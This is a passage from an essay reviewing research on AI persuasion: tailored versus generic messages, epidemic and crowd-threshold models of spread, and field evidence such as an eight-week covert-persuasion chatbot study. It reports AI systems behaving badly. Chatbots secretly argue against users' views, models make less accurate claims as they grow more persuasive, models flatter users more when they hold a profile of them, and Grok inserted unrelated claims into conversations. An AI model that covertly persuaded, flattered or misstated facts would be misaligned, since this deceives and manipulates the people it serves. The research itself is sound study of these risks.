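Premise 4 matters only if a message written for one person is more persuasive than a good message written for everybody. An airline's assistant can exploit a customer's money troubles by saying that a voucher will help, but the airline might sell just as many vouchers by telling every customer the same thing. Few experiments make this comparison. Some compare the tailored message with one meant for a different kind of person, and others compare an AI that has personal data with a human who has none. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one experiment that explicitly used personalization among those it reviewed.

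### Adverts matched to personality

Tailoring looked powerful in a field experiment that Sandra Matz and colleagues published in 2017. They predicted Facebook users' personalities and showed them adverts written to match. The experiment involved more than 3.5 million people and found differences in what they bought, according to *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality*.

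Facebook's software makes the result hard to interpret. An advertiser chooses an audience, but the platform selects which members of that audience see each advert, favouring those predicted to respond. Suppose 3% of the people shown the matched advert would have bought the product anyway, compared with 2% of those shown the mismatched advert. The matched advert would then sell 50% more through targeting alone, even if tailoring its wording made no difference.

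Survey experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide who sees what. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages for different personalities. Their four studies had 1,788 participants in total, according to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026). In one study, people rated several iPhone adverts and said how much they would pay for the phone. After the advert written for extraverts, people said they would pay $33 more for each standard deviation higher they scored on extraversion. The equivalent figure for openness to experience was $19, which could be due to chance (p = 0.085).

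The analysis adjusted for each person's average rating of all the adverts, so the result isn't due to some people liking every advert more. This is good evidence of a pattern difference, but it doesn't show that a company should tailor its adverts. Suppose the advert for extraverts brings offers of $733 from outgoing people and $667 from shy ones, while a plain advert brings $740 from both. Outgoing people respond more to the advert for extraverts than shy people do, but the company should still show everyone the plain advert because it brings higher offers from both groups.

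Research on political adverts has a similar gap. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) asked people to rate how persuasive they found ten Facebook-style adverts. People gave higher ratings to adverts that suited their personality, and *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) found that a warning did not remove this advantage. But the warning study compared adverts that matched a person's openness with adverts that didn't, so the matched adverts may have seemed more persuasive only because the mismatched ones were bad. Ratings of persuasiveness are also an imperfect guide to persuasion. A meta-analysis that Simchon and colleagues cite found a correlation of 0.41 between these ratings and measured attitudes or intentions.

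*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-written adverts with human-written ones, testing tailored and general adverts in separate studies. When the adverts were tailored to a personality trait, people chose the AI's version 51.1% of the time, which is roughly even. When they used general appeals such as authority or scarcity, that figure was 59.1%. This suggests that AI has a bigger advantage over humans when writing for a general audience. But no participant chose between a tailored advert and a general one, so the studies don't directly show whether tailoring makes an advert more persuasive.

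In 2023, Ben Tappin and colleagues tested political messages in advance, used machine learning to work out which ones suited which kinds of people, and compared this strategy with untargeted ones. Hackenburg and Margetts describe it as the most extensive evaluation up to that point in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024). Tailoring had a significant advantage, but mainly on one issue, and using more information about people added little.

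### Tailored and generic messages from GPT-4

Hackenburg and Margetts then tested whether GPT-4 could do better by writing a new message for each person. Participants gave details such as their age, education and party, and read a message of about 200 words on one of four political issues. Some messages used the reader's true details, some used false ones, and some made the best case GPT-4 could write for a general audience. The table shows how far each kind of message moved opinion, in percentage points, compared with no message.

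| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Generic | Tailored to false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

The average difference between tailored and generic messages could be due to chance (p = 0.226), but on China and NATO the generic message was significantly more persuasive. The tailoring gap can't be negative because it assumes a sender who can fall back on the generic message, but GPT-4 had to use the reader's details even when they were irrelevant to the best argument.

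Using more details about the reader didn't help either. Each extra detail added 0.13 points on average (p = 0.20), and messages that used nine details did no better than messages that used one. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what groups of Americans think, or reduced each group to a stereotype. A retired Republican teacher may find an argument aimed at a typical Republican slightly insulting. The best argument for sanctions on China may also depend on facts about China rather than on who reads it.

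Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reached a similar result with two experiments on Americans, one about immigration (1,862 people) and one about schools (1,819 people). GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view in one of four ways:

- a single generic message
- a single message that drew on the person's traits and beliefs
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued its case
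- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it drew out the person's own reasons for changing their mind

Most of these moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points. The tailored message did about as well as the generic one, and the motivational interview was often the weakest. The experiments could detect differences of about 1.5 points or more, so they rule out a large gain from tailoring but not a small one.

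Argyle and colleagues also tested a mild form of tailoring. They deliberately varied how GPT-4 presented the case and not the case itself. When another model summarized the main argument of each message in a sentence, the summaries were much the same for all four approaches. A campaign would go further and talk to one voter about hospitals and another about taxes.

### A debating experiment and its correction

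*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) is the most widely cited evidence for tailoring. In the experiment, 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Half of the opponents could see the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. The researchers chose at random which side each participant had to argue. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, which lasted about ten minutes.

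GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2% compared with a human opponent who had no data. An 81.2% increase on even odds (1 to 1) gives odds of 1.812 to 1, which means GPT-4 with data was the more persuasive of the two 64.4% of the time, leaving out ties.

The 81.2% combines the effect of using GPT-4 with the effect of the data. Without the data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9% over a human, though that difference could be due to chance. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.49, so the data seem to have raised the odds by about 49%. The original article reported that the difference between GPT-4 with and without the data was significant (p = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) published an *Author Correction* to fix a calculation error. The correct p-value is 0.07, and they now say the comparison can't establish that personalization adds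 anything.

If 30 in 100 people would agree with GPT-4 after a debate in which it had no personal data about them, a 48.7% increase in the odds would raise that to 39. The confidence interval, from −2.9% to +127.6%, corresponds to a range of 29 to 49. The experiment is compatible with either a large benefit from personal data or none, so it doesn't contradict the studies that found little benefit.

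The version of GPT-4 without personal data was also a weak opponent. The researchers told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and on average, people who debated it ended up slightly more convinced of the side they had been arguing. Personal details can improve a message more when the generic version isn't persuasive.

### When the AI gets the person wrong

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested tailoring in appeals for charity. They sorted Americans into 24 groups by age, sex, politics and religiosity. GPT-4.5 and human writers then wrote short social media posts asking for donations to six cancer charities. Each participant saw six posts, one for each charity. Two were generic, two were tailored to the participant's group, and two were tailored to the opposite group. Participants could divide a real ten-cent bonus between the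 charities and themselves.

In the first experiment, with 658 people, false personalization reduced donations, and accurate personalization did no better than a generic post. In the second, with 642 people, accurate personalization helped. Accurately personalized posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for falsely personalized ones. The human writers in the second experiment wrote for people like themselves, which may have improved their personalized posts.

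Because the bonus was fixed, people could give more to one charity by giving less to another. Someone who moves a cent from the charity with the generic post to the one with the personalized post doesn't give more in total. That shift still benefits a charity competing with others, but the 2.6-point gain doesn't show that personalization would raise total donations by that much.

Personalizing a post for the wrong kind of person reduced its persuasiveness more when the AI wrote it. In the second experiment, people rated GPT-4.5's personalized and generic posts as equally persuasive (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7), but rated its falsely personalized posts only 4.55. For posts by humans, the three ratings did not differ significantly. GPT-4.5 may have followed the description of its audience more closely, which would make its posts less persuasive when the description was wrong. The errors were also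 extreme, since an older, religious, conservative man got a post meant for a young, secular, liberal woman. A real system that misjudged his religion might still get his age right.

### Seventy-seven thousand conversations

The studies described so far tailored messages using fairly thin profiles, and most people read only one message. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025) suggested that personalization might help more in a conversation. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a scale large enough to detect even a small gain.

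Across three studies with 76,977 participants in the UK, 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. People rated their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers personalized the conversations in three ways:

1. They gave the model the person's starting opinion and their written explanation of it.
2. They trained models on earlier persuasive conversations, about half of which came with the person's opinion, explanation and nine further details, such as age, party and trust in AI.
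3. They trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind most, using the same information.

On average, personalization added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points. No method in any of the studies added more than 1 point. The gain is real, but it is only about a twentieth of what the models achieved without the information. Other changes did much more:

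| Change to the AI | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Information about the person | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| A reward model choosing the replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | 3.50 |

Telling models to use facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.34 points to 10.60. This worked better than seven alternatives, including storytelling, appeals to the person's moral values, and deep canvassing, in which the model first asks about the person's views. Models told to use moral appeals or deep canvassing were less persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

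Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but accuracy fell as persuasion rose. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that combining the most effective methods would move people 15.9 points, with about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. But false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive. Accuracy may fall because a model that has to make many claims runs out of true ones.

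### Why the studies disagree

Much of the apparent disagreement between these results comes from what each study compared. The studies that found clear gains mostly compared a matched message with a mismatched one, or an AI that had data about the person with a human. The generic message was also stronger in some studies than in others. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to a sentence or two at a time, while Hackenburg and Margetts let it write 200 words, and tailoring could add less to the longer generic message.

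The different units also make the results hard to compare. An 81.2% increase in odds can't be compared directly with 0.43 points, because its size in points depends on how many people would have agreed anyway. If only 5 in 100 people would otherwise agree, a 48.7% increase in the odds brings that to about 7. Ratings, donations and opinions are also different outcomes, and a message that people call persuasive may not change what they think.

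The studies also gave the AI different kinds of information. Age and party are poor clues to which argument someone will find convincing. Personality may be a better clue in advertising, where the product stays the same and only the mood of the advert changes. The AI can also tailor its message to the situation. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) reports that replies to hateful posts can be more persuasive when they are adapted to the context. None of these studies used the kind of secret a manipulator would most want to know, such as a gambling debt.

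Tailoring matters most when the sender can make only one argument. A poster has room for one argument, so the poster is wasted if that argument is the wrong one for the reader. Someone who makes 20 arguments in a conversation can include the right one without knowing which it is.

### A lever that works on nearly everyone

One reading of the evidence is that much the same thing persuades everyone: a lot of relevant information. If so, differences between people never protected societies much, and AI would be dangerous because it can supply so many arguments to anyone who listens. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues lean towards this reading, saying that the small gain from personalization supports theories in which people respond to messages in similar ways, as viewers did to the campaign adverts in Coppock's experiments.

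The contest between AI and expert persuaders provides the best support for this reading. Hackenburg and colleagues pitted AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had researched the issues for about eight hours each. AI beat them by 4.6 points. It still won by 4.1 points after 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their own past conversations.

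The AI lost this lead when the researchers limited it to roughly the speed and length of the coached debaters' messages. It then tied with the debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Without these limits, it answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. With them, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

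The AI's lead over humans was also statistically significant in 45 of the 49 groups of listeners the researchers examined, and on all ten issues. The lead measures the difference between AI and human persuaders, so listeners could still have differed in how much either one persuaded them. It was 7.0 points among people who knew little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more, as we would expect if new information persuades people.

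But information is less effective when the aim is to get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots ask people in the UK to sign real petitions. In the second of their two studies, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points on average. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective way to get signatures, raising the share by 16.2 points. Helping people plan how they would act raised it by 21.2 points. The most effective chatbot, which could choose and combine strategies during the conversation, raised it by 23.7 points.

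That last result suggests that adapting to people helps, but doesn't prove it. The chatbot may have done well because it used several strategies on everyone. The petition experiments do show one difference between people that a campaign could exploit. Conversations changed opinions mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, and produced signatures mostly among people who did. A campaign could find out which group someone was in by asking them.

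### Conversation as tailoring

The other reading is that a chatbot tailors its message whenever it answers what someone has said. Suppose a woman opposes a new railway because she thinks it will go over budget. A leaflet about cutting carbon emissions misses her objection, but a chatbot that knows nothing about her can ask why she is against the railway and then talk about costs. People in both groups had conversations, so on this reading both groups received tailored messages, and the 0.43 points measure only the benefit of knowing someone's reasons a few minutes early.

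Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also compared having a conversation with a model to reading a 200-word message from it. Conversation was 2.94 points more persuasive with GPT-4o and 3.60 points more persuasive with GPT-4.5. The paper gives these gains as 41% and 52%, although 2.94 is about 48% of the 6.1 points it reports for GPT-4o's message. Talking with people increased persuasion several times as much as having a profile of them.

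However, besides being able to respond, a nine-minute conversation contains more arguments than a 200-word message and holds people's attention for longer. The experiments by Argyle and colleagues kept the core arguments much the same in every version and found no clear advantage for conversation. But their conversations were short, and keeping the arguments so similar gave the chatbot less scope to switch from arguing about carbon to arguing about costs.

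The contest with human debaters also can't show how much a persuader gains by responding to a person's objections, because the humans responded to them too. The tie at equal speed shows only that AI is no better than a champion debater at using 50 words. Longer messages may make responding easier, since there is room to answer three objections in 294 words but perhaps only one in 51. However, human persuaders who relied on stories, values or careful listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

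Both readings can also be partly true. Hackenburg and colleagues say they can't tell from their data why more claims persuade more. Each claim may add a little, or a long list may make the case look strong. A long list is also more likely to include an argument that suits a particular person. If only one claim in 20 would move a given listener, 12 claims have a 46% chance of including at least one that does (1 − 0.95¹²), and 37 claims have an 85% chance. In that case, people's differences protect them from a short message, but the AI can overcome that protection by making more claims, without learning anything about them.

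### An experiment that could separate the readings

Researchers could test this by letting a chatbot respond to people while controlling which arguments it uses. Suppose 9,000 opponents of the railway each talk to a chatbot that supports it. In every conversation, the chatbot acknowledges what the person says and makes the same number of claims in the same number of words. For a third of the people, it picks the arguments that best answer their reasons for opposing the railway. For another third, it uses the arguments that work best on average. For the last third, it uses arguments that it picked for somebody else.

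If dense information works on everyone, views should change by about the same amount in all three groups. If conversation works by tailoring, views should change most among people who hear arguments chosen for them and least among those who hear arguments chosen for someone else. The experiment would need a short version with three claims and a long one with 30. If a long list works because it contains something for everybody, choosing the right arguments should matter a lot in the short version and hardly at all in the long one.

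An experiment of feasible size can detect even a small effect of tailoring. If opinions vary between people with a standard deviation of 15 points, after allowing for where each person started, comparing two groups of 3,000 gives a standard error of about 0.4 points (2 × 15/√6,000). That comparison would detect a difference of a little over 1 point 80% of the time, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had more than eight times as many participants.

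### What researchers haven't tried

In every experiment described here, the AI had only brief contact with each person. A personal assistant might have months of conversations to draw on, including how its user reacted to earlier advice. Repetition could matter because the effects of one conversation fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. They note that nobody knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

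Some studies have tested emotional appeals, but mostly in forms that treat everyone alike. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues used eight strategies to persuade people to sign petitions, including an emotional one, which increased signatures. Wei and colleagues describe other experiments in which a chatbot asking for donations varied its emotional language and apparent personality. This changed how much people trusted it, but had no consistent effect on what they gave. None of these chatbots tried to find out what a particular person feared and then use it. Researchers have good ethical reasons not to run that experiment on people who are grieving or in debt, so evidence may remain scarcest for the people tailoring could harm most.

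None of these experiments has trained a system on one person's responses. The reward model in the largest study learned from 56,283 conversations with many different people, so it could learn what tends to work on 40-year-old women who distrust AI, but not what works on a particular woman in that group. Even the chatbot that measured people's heart rates had only a few minutes to adapt. In the earlier calculation, it took 144 comparisons to find out reliably which of two appeals works better on one person. That is too many for a survey, but an assistant that tried one appeal a day could finish in under five months if it could detect whether each attempt had worked.

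## From individual differences to effects on a whole society

Even an assistant that learned exactly which appeals work on its user would influence only one person. How hard a society is to manipulate also depends on what people do afterwards, such as repeating claims, copying their neighbours and voting. Premise 3, that a varied society moves less than a uniform one, could therefore be true when a million people each read an advert alone but false when they talk to each other, or the reverse.

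### How variety slows an epidemic

The strongest mathematical support for premise 3 comes from the study of disease. Suppose each infected person infects R others at the start of an outbreak, when nobody is immune. The outbreak begins to shrink once enough people are immune that each infected person infects fewer than one other. If everyone is equally susceptible, the share who must be immune is 1 − 1/R, or two-thirds when R is 3.

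Gomes, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Individual variation in susceptibility or exposure to SARS-CoV-2*, argue that the share is lower when people differ. Montalbán, Corder and Gomes (2020), in *Herd immunity under individual variation and reinfection*, derive the formula:

share who must be immune = 1 − (1/R)^(1/(1 + CV²))

CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of people's susceptibility divided by its mean. It is 0 if everyone is equally susceptible. When it is 1, the most susceptible tenth of people have about a third of the population's total susceptibility. The table shows the results for R = 3. The last column comes from the same model and is higher because people who are already ill keep infecting others after the outbreak starts to shrink.

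| CV | Share immune when the outbreak starts to shrink | Share infected by the end if nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 94% |
| 1 | 42% | 67% |
| 2 | 20% | 33% |

Variety helps because the disease reaches the most susceptible people first. With a CV of 1, once 42% of people have caught it, the other 58% are on average only 58% as susceptible as the population was at the start. Each case then infects about one person (3 × 0.58 × 0.58).

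This protection comes entirely from level differences, which matter in an epidemic because each infection changes how many more can follow. They gave no protection against a single advert sent to everyone.

This protection depends on many of the most susceptible people catching the disease. When 42% of people have caught it, someone three times as susceptible as average has an 89% chance of having caught it, compared with 17% for someone a quarter as susceptible as average.

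The formula holds when susceptibility follows a gamma distribution (a family of curves that can have a long tail of very susceptible people), when people mix at random, and when those who recover stay immune. It applies only to immunity gained through infection. A campaign that vaccinated people at random would still have to reach 67% of people, because it would not reach the most susceptible first. The same would be true of a course in resisting manipulation, if resistance worked like immunity and people were selected for the course at random.

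Britton, Ball and Trapman (2020), in *A mathematical model reveals the influence of population heterogeneity on herd immunity*, estimated that differences in age and social activity could lower the herd immunity threshold for Covid to about 40%. But differences in activity can also help an outbreak start, because sociable people are more likely to catch a disease and pass it to more people. In the model by Montalbán and colleagues, R, the average number of people each case infects, is proportional to 1 + CV² when people differ in their number of contacts, where CV is the standard deviation of that number divided by its mean. Suppose a disease would die out in a population where everyone had the same number of contacts, because each case would infect only 0.5 others. With the same average number of contacts but a CV of 2, each case would infect 2.5 others. The few supersharers who post most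 links to fake news could help a rumour start spreading in a similar way.

The protection may also be temporary. Tkachenko, Maslov and colleagues point out in *Time-dependent heterogeneity leads to transient suppression of the COVID-19 epidemic* (2021) that much of the variation in people's social activity is short-lived. Someone may go to three parties one week and none the next. Using data from the first Covid wave in American cities and states, they estimated that the equivalent of 1 + CV² was between 4 and 5 during the wave but only about 2 in the long run. With an R of 3, the outbreak would start to shrink after 20% to 24% of people had been infected, but lasting protection would require 42%. New waves could follow as different people became sociable. If different people are also vulnerable to manipulation at different times, a rumour that has died out could spread again a few months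 later.

### Diversity and disease in crops and animals

Biologists have tested the effect of pattern differences more directly by studying parasites, many of which infect some genetic types of host better than others. *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?* (Gibson and Nguyen, 2020) combined 102 studies. In experiments, genetic diversity reduced parasitism by about 50% in crops and about 20% in other hosts. Crops may benefit more because breeders know which varieties resist a disease and can choose the mixture accordingly.

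In wild populations, host diversity and infection had no consistent relationship. One possible reason is that parasites do best against the most common type of host, which gives rare types an advantage and increases diversity. Heavily infected populations could then be the more diverse ones. A survey comparing countries with varied opinions to countries with uniform ones could be just as misleading if manipulation itself changed how varied those opinions were.

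Paplauskas (2026) reanalysed 211 comparisons, mostly in animals, in *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model*. Diversity clearly reduced the success of parasites that infect only one species. The estimates for parasites that infect several species also suggested protection, but could have been due to chance. A parasite that infects one species is like a message that works on one kind of person, while one that infects several is like the dense factual arguments that seem to persuade nearly everyone. If persuasion works mainly through such arguments, diversity may offer little protection against it.

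The comparisons are also relevant to premise 5, since a sender with many messages is a little like a genetically diverse population of parasites. Among specialist parasites, host diversity protected at least as well against diverse populations (an effect of 0.76 standard deviations) as against uniform ones (0.54). However, nearly all the uniform parasite populations were in laboratories and most of the diverse ones were in the field, so other differences between the two settings may have affected the result. The analogy is imperfect because an AI system can choose its message after meeting the person, while a parasite lands on whichever host it meets.

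### Where ideas differ from germs

Believing one rumour doesn't make a person immune to the next, and may make them easier to fool, since familiar claims are more believable. In Montalbán and colleagues' model, a disease persists when immunity is too weak, however much people vary. If people who have recovered are still more than 1/R times as likely to catch the disease as they were at first (a third, when R is 3), it never dies out and everyone eventually catches it, repeatedly.

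People also don't necessarily pass on what they come to believe. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans, in which chatbots argued for or against a conspiracy theory that each participant was unsure about. The chatbots could substantially raise or lower belief. When participants then wrote mock social media posts, arguments against the theory had a large effect on what they wrote, but arguments for it had little. If this holds outside the experiments, chains of persuasion will be short. For example, if a chatbot convinced 1,000 people of a conspiracy theory and each believer convinced 0.2 others on average, there would be only 1,250 believers in total.

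Short chains of person-to-person spread limit the harm from each conversation, but they also mean that the protection described by the epidemic formula is small. The formula applies to spread between people, and a chatbot with a million users can reach each of them directly.

### Crowds that tip

A person can catch flu from a single contact, but many people join a protest or adopt an opinion only after seeing several others do so. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much this can matter with a model that gives each member of a crowd a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person will.

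Suppose 100 people have the thresholds 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts, which is enough for the person with threshold 1, and the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2. Eventually all 100 join. If everyone has a threshold of 50 instead, nobody joins. In this example, variety makes the crowd easier to set off, even though the average threshold is almost the same in both cases (49.5 and 50).

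Small changes can also stop the process. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by a second person with threshold 2, one person joins and the other 99 stay out. A manipulator could restart the cascade with one fake participant, since everyone would then see two people taking part. In the crowd where everyone has a threshold of 50, the manipulator would need 50. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) counts changing what people think others believe or will do as a form of persuasion. This form of persuasion could work in a threshold crowd without changing anyone's opinion of the cause.

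Real crowds are probably less sensitive to small changes than the one in this example. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in people's behaviour makes the outcome depend less on who is in the crowd. If someone with a threshold of 2 occasionally joins after seeing only one other person, that closes the gap without any help.

Variety can also stop a cascade. In a crowd with one agitator and 99 people who each have a threshold of 1, everyone joins. If 50 of the 99 instead have a threshold of 80, only 50 people join. Whether variety protects a crowd therefore depends on where its members' thresholds lie, not only on how much they differ.

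### When susceptible people know one another

The epidemic formula and Granovetter's crowd model both leave out who knows whom. Luca Luceri and colleagues found that susceptible people, meaning those who readily adopt what others post, tend to be connected to one another in online networks.

Suppose 5% of people will pass on a rumour, and everyone has ten contacts. If the 5% are scattered at random, each of them passes it to 0.5 other spreaders on average, and the rumour dies out after reaching about two spreaders. If 40% of their contacts are also spreaders, each passes it to four other spreaders, and it can reach nearly the whole group, or about 50,000 people in a city of a million. Most people outside the group would hear little of it, because few of their contacts belong to the group.

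Clustering therefore lets a rumour spread that would have died out in a well-mixed population, but it also limits how far the rumour goes. That may be enough for a manipulator who wants to recruit a few thousand people to a cause, but one who needs a majority will have to find another message for everybody else, and tailoring could help with that.

### Close elections

Differences between people may greatly reduce the effect of manipulation without changing who wins an election. Suppose a million people vote and the leading candidate is ahead by 4,000 votes. To make the runner-up win, a manipulator needs to switch 2,001 of the leader's voters. If people's differences reduce the number who switch from 10,000 to 5,000, the runner-up still wins.

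Most elections aren't that close. Suppose winning margins are spread evenly between 0 and 40 percentage points, and a manipulator's favoured candidate would lose half the time without interference. Switching 1% of voters to that candidate changes the margin by 2 points, so it changes the winner in one election in 40. The manipulator also has to act before knowing which elections will be close, and the other side may be switching voters too.

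### When everyone asks the same few models

So far, we have treated variety in the population as fixed. But AI may reduce it if people who once got their opinions from different newspapers, friends and teachers start asking the same few chatbots.

Small biases tend to cancel out across many independent sources, but not when people share a source. A society can therefore become easier to influence even if no individual does. Suppose each source pushes its users 5 points to the left or right, with equal chance. If a million people each have their own independent source, the average push is typically about 0.005 points. If they divide equally between four AI models with independent biases, the average is typically 2.5 points. If all four models lean the same way because their makers trained them on similar text, the average is 5 points.

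A single company can spread a claim widely through its chatbot. In May 2025, for example, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball and sinus treatments (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). Users quickly noticed because the claims were so out of place. A slight preference for one side of an economic debate would be harder to spot.

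Evidence that people are becoming more alike is still limited. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* cites research from 2024 and 2026 showing that language patterns typical of AI models have entered human speech and writing. It also cites work by Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) in which AI tools shifted people's views on policy issues, sometimes without their awareness. But people who share vocabulary may still hold different opinions, and the average view can shift without the differences between people shrinking.

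Chatbots could keep opinions from converging by telling both a socialist and a libertarian that they are right. According to the same review, models tend to agree with their users, and studies from 2026 found that they do so more when they have a stored profile of the user.

The paper's simulation of 50,000 group discussions can't show which effect is stronger. Language models played both the people and the AI adviser, discussing 50 controversial statements over seven rounds. The paper acknowledges that such simulations can understate differences between social groups. This is a serious weakness here because the simulated people may have been too alike from the start.

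### Large effects in experiments, little visible persuasion

A different explanation for why societies are hard to manipulate is that most people never give a manipulator their attention. In experiments, AI has beaten champion debaters and raised nearly three times as much for charity as professional canvassers (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*). *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looked for similar effects in politics and found almost none.

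Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans spent about 90% of this and lost badly. Polls also underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas Tadepalli would expect the opposite if the adverts had produced a late swing to the Republicans. When one campaign used chatbots to text voters, 1.7% replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. This is about 17 to 34 of every 10,000 people contacted.

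This evidence rules out a huge effect more convincingly than a small one. Republicans might have lost by more without the adverts, and a four-point polling error could easily hide a one-point effect. An AI-generated advert also can't answer a viewer's objections, so its failure is weak evidence about chatbots.

Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But OpenAI could report only the operations it had caught, and more skilful ones might have escaped notice.

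#### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

The experiment by Velez and colleagues provides much better evidence. They built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for the next eight weeks. One group's chatbot secretly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

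Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which was barely distinguishable from zero, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the estimated changes were 1 percentage point for the secret persuasion and 21 for the open conversation.

The secret arguments often did not reach their audience. After five weeks, only a third of the people in that group had received a message that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen, but 40% of the group still had not seen a mention of basic income by the end of the experiment.

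Limited reach explains only part of the tenfold gap. For people who received at least one argument because of the secret instruction, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations. So reaching everyone might have doubled the average effect, but it would still have been about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The secret arguments were short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People likely to receive more of the secret arguments didn't change their views more.

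The open conversation also had an advantage in timing, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while some of the secret arguments were weeks old. In a separate test, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that quietly favoured social media. Opinions shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and the shift was still 0.101 three weeks later. A slanted chatbot can therefore have a noticeable effect when users have come to discuss the topic it is slanted on.

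#### Attention, competition and distrust

A rough calculation shows how much attention matters. Suppose a campaign texts 10,000 voters, 1.7% reply, and each conversation has a 10% chance of winning a vote. The campaign would gain 17 votes. Doubling that chance to 20% through tailoring would gain another 17, but so would doubling the reply rate to 3.4%. This may be why AI has not made persuasion much cheaper. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, a chatbot costs $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

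Competing messages reduce the total effect further. If one side's chatbots move voters 3 points and the other side's move them 2 points back, the election result changes by only 1 point. People's friends, newspapers and existing loyalties may also weaken the effect, and participants in most experiments don't hear from friends or newspapers during the conversation.

People may also distrust the chatbot. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, draw on transcripts from an earlier experiment in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Belief in the theories fell on average, but the people most invested in a theory often resisted. Some treated the chatbot as naive, and one told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." People like these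 may be the ones debunkers most want to reach.

In the eight-week experiment, participants with the secretly persuasive chatbot rated it as more biased and more likely to be trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it. These differences were only about 0.12 standard deviations, and participants trusted and used the chatbot about as much as the control group did. Distrust could limit a company that tried harder to persuade people, but in this experiment it was too weak to explain why the secret arguments had so little effect.

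#### Effects that are hard to see or still to come

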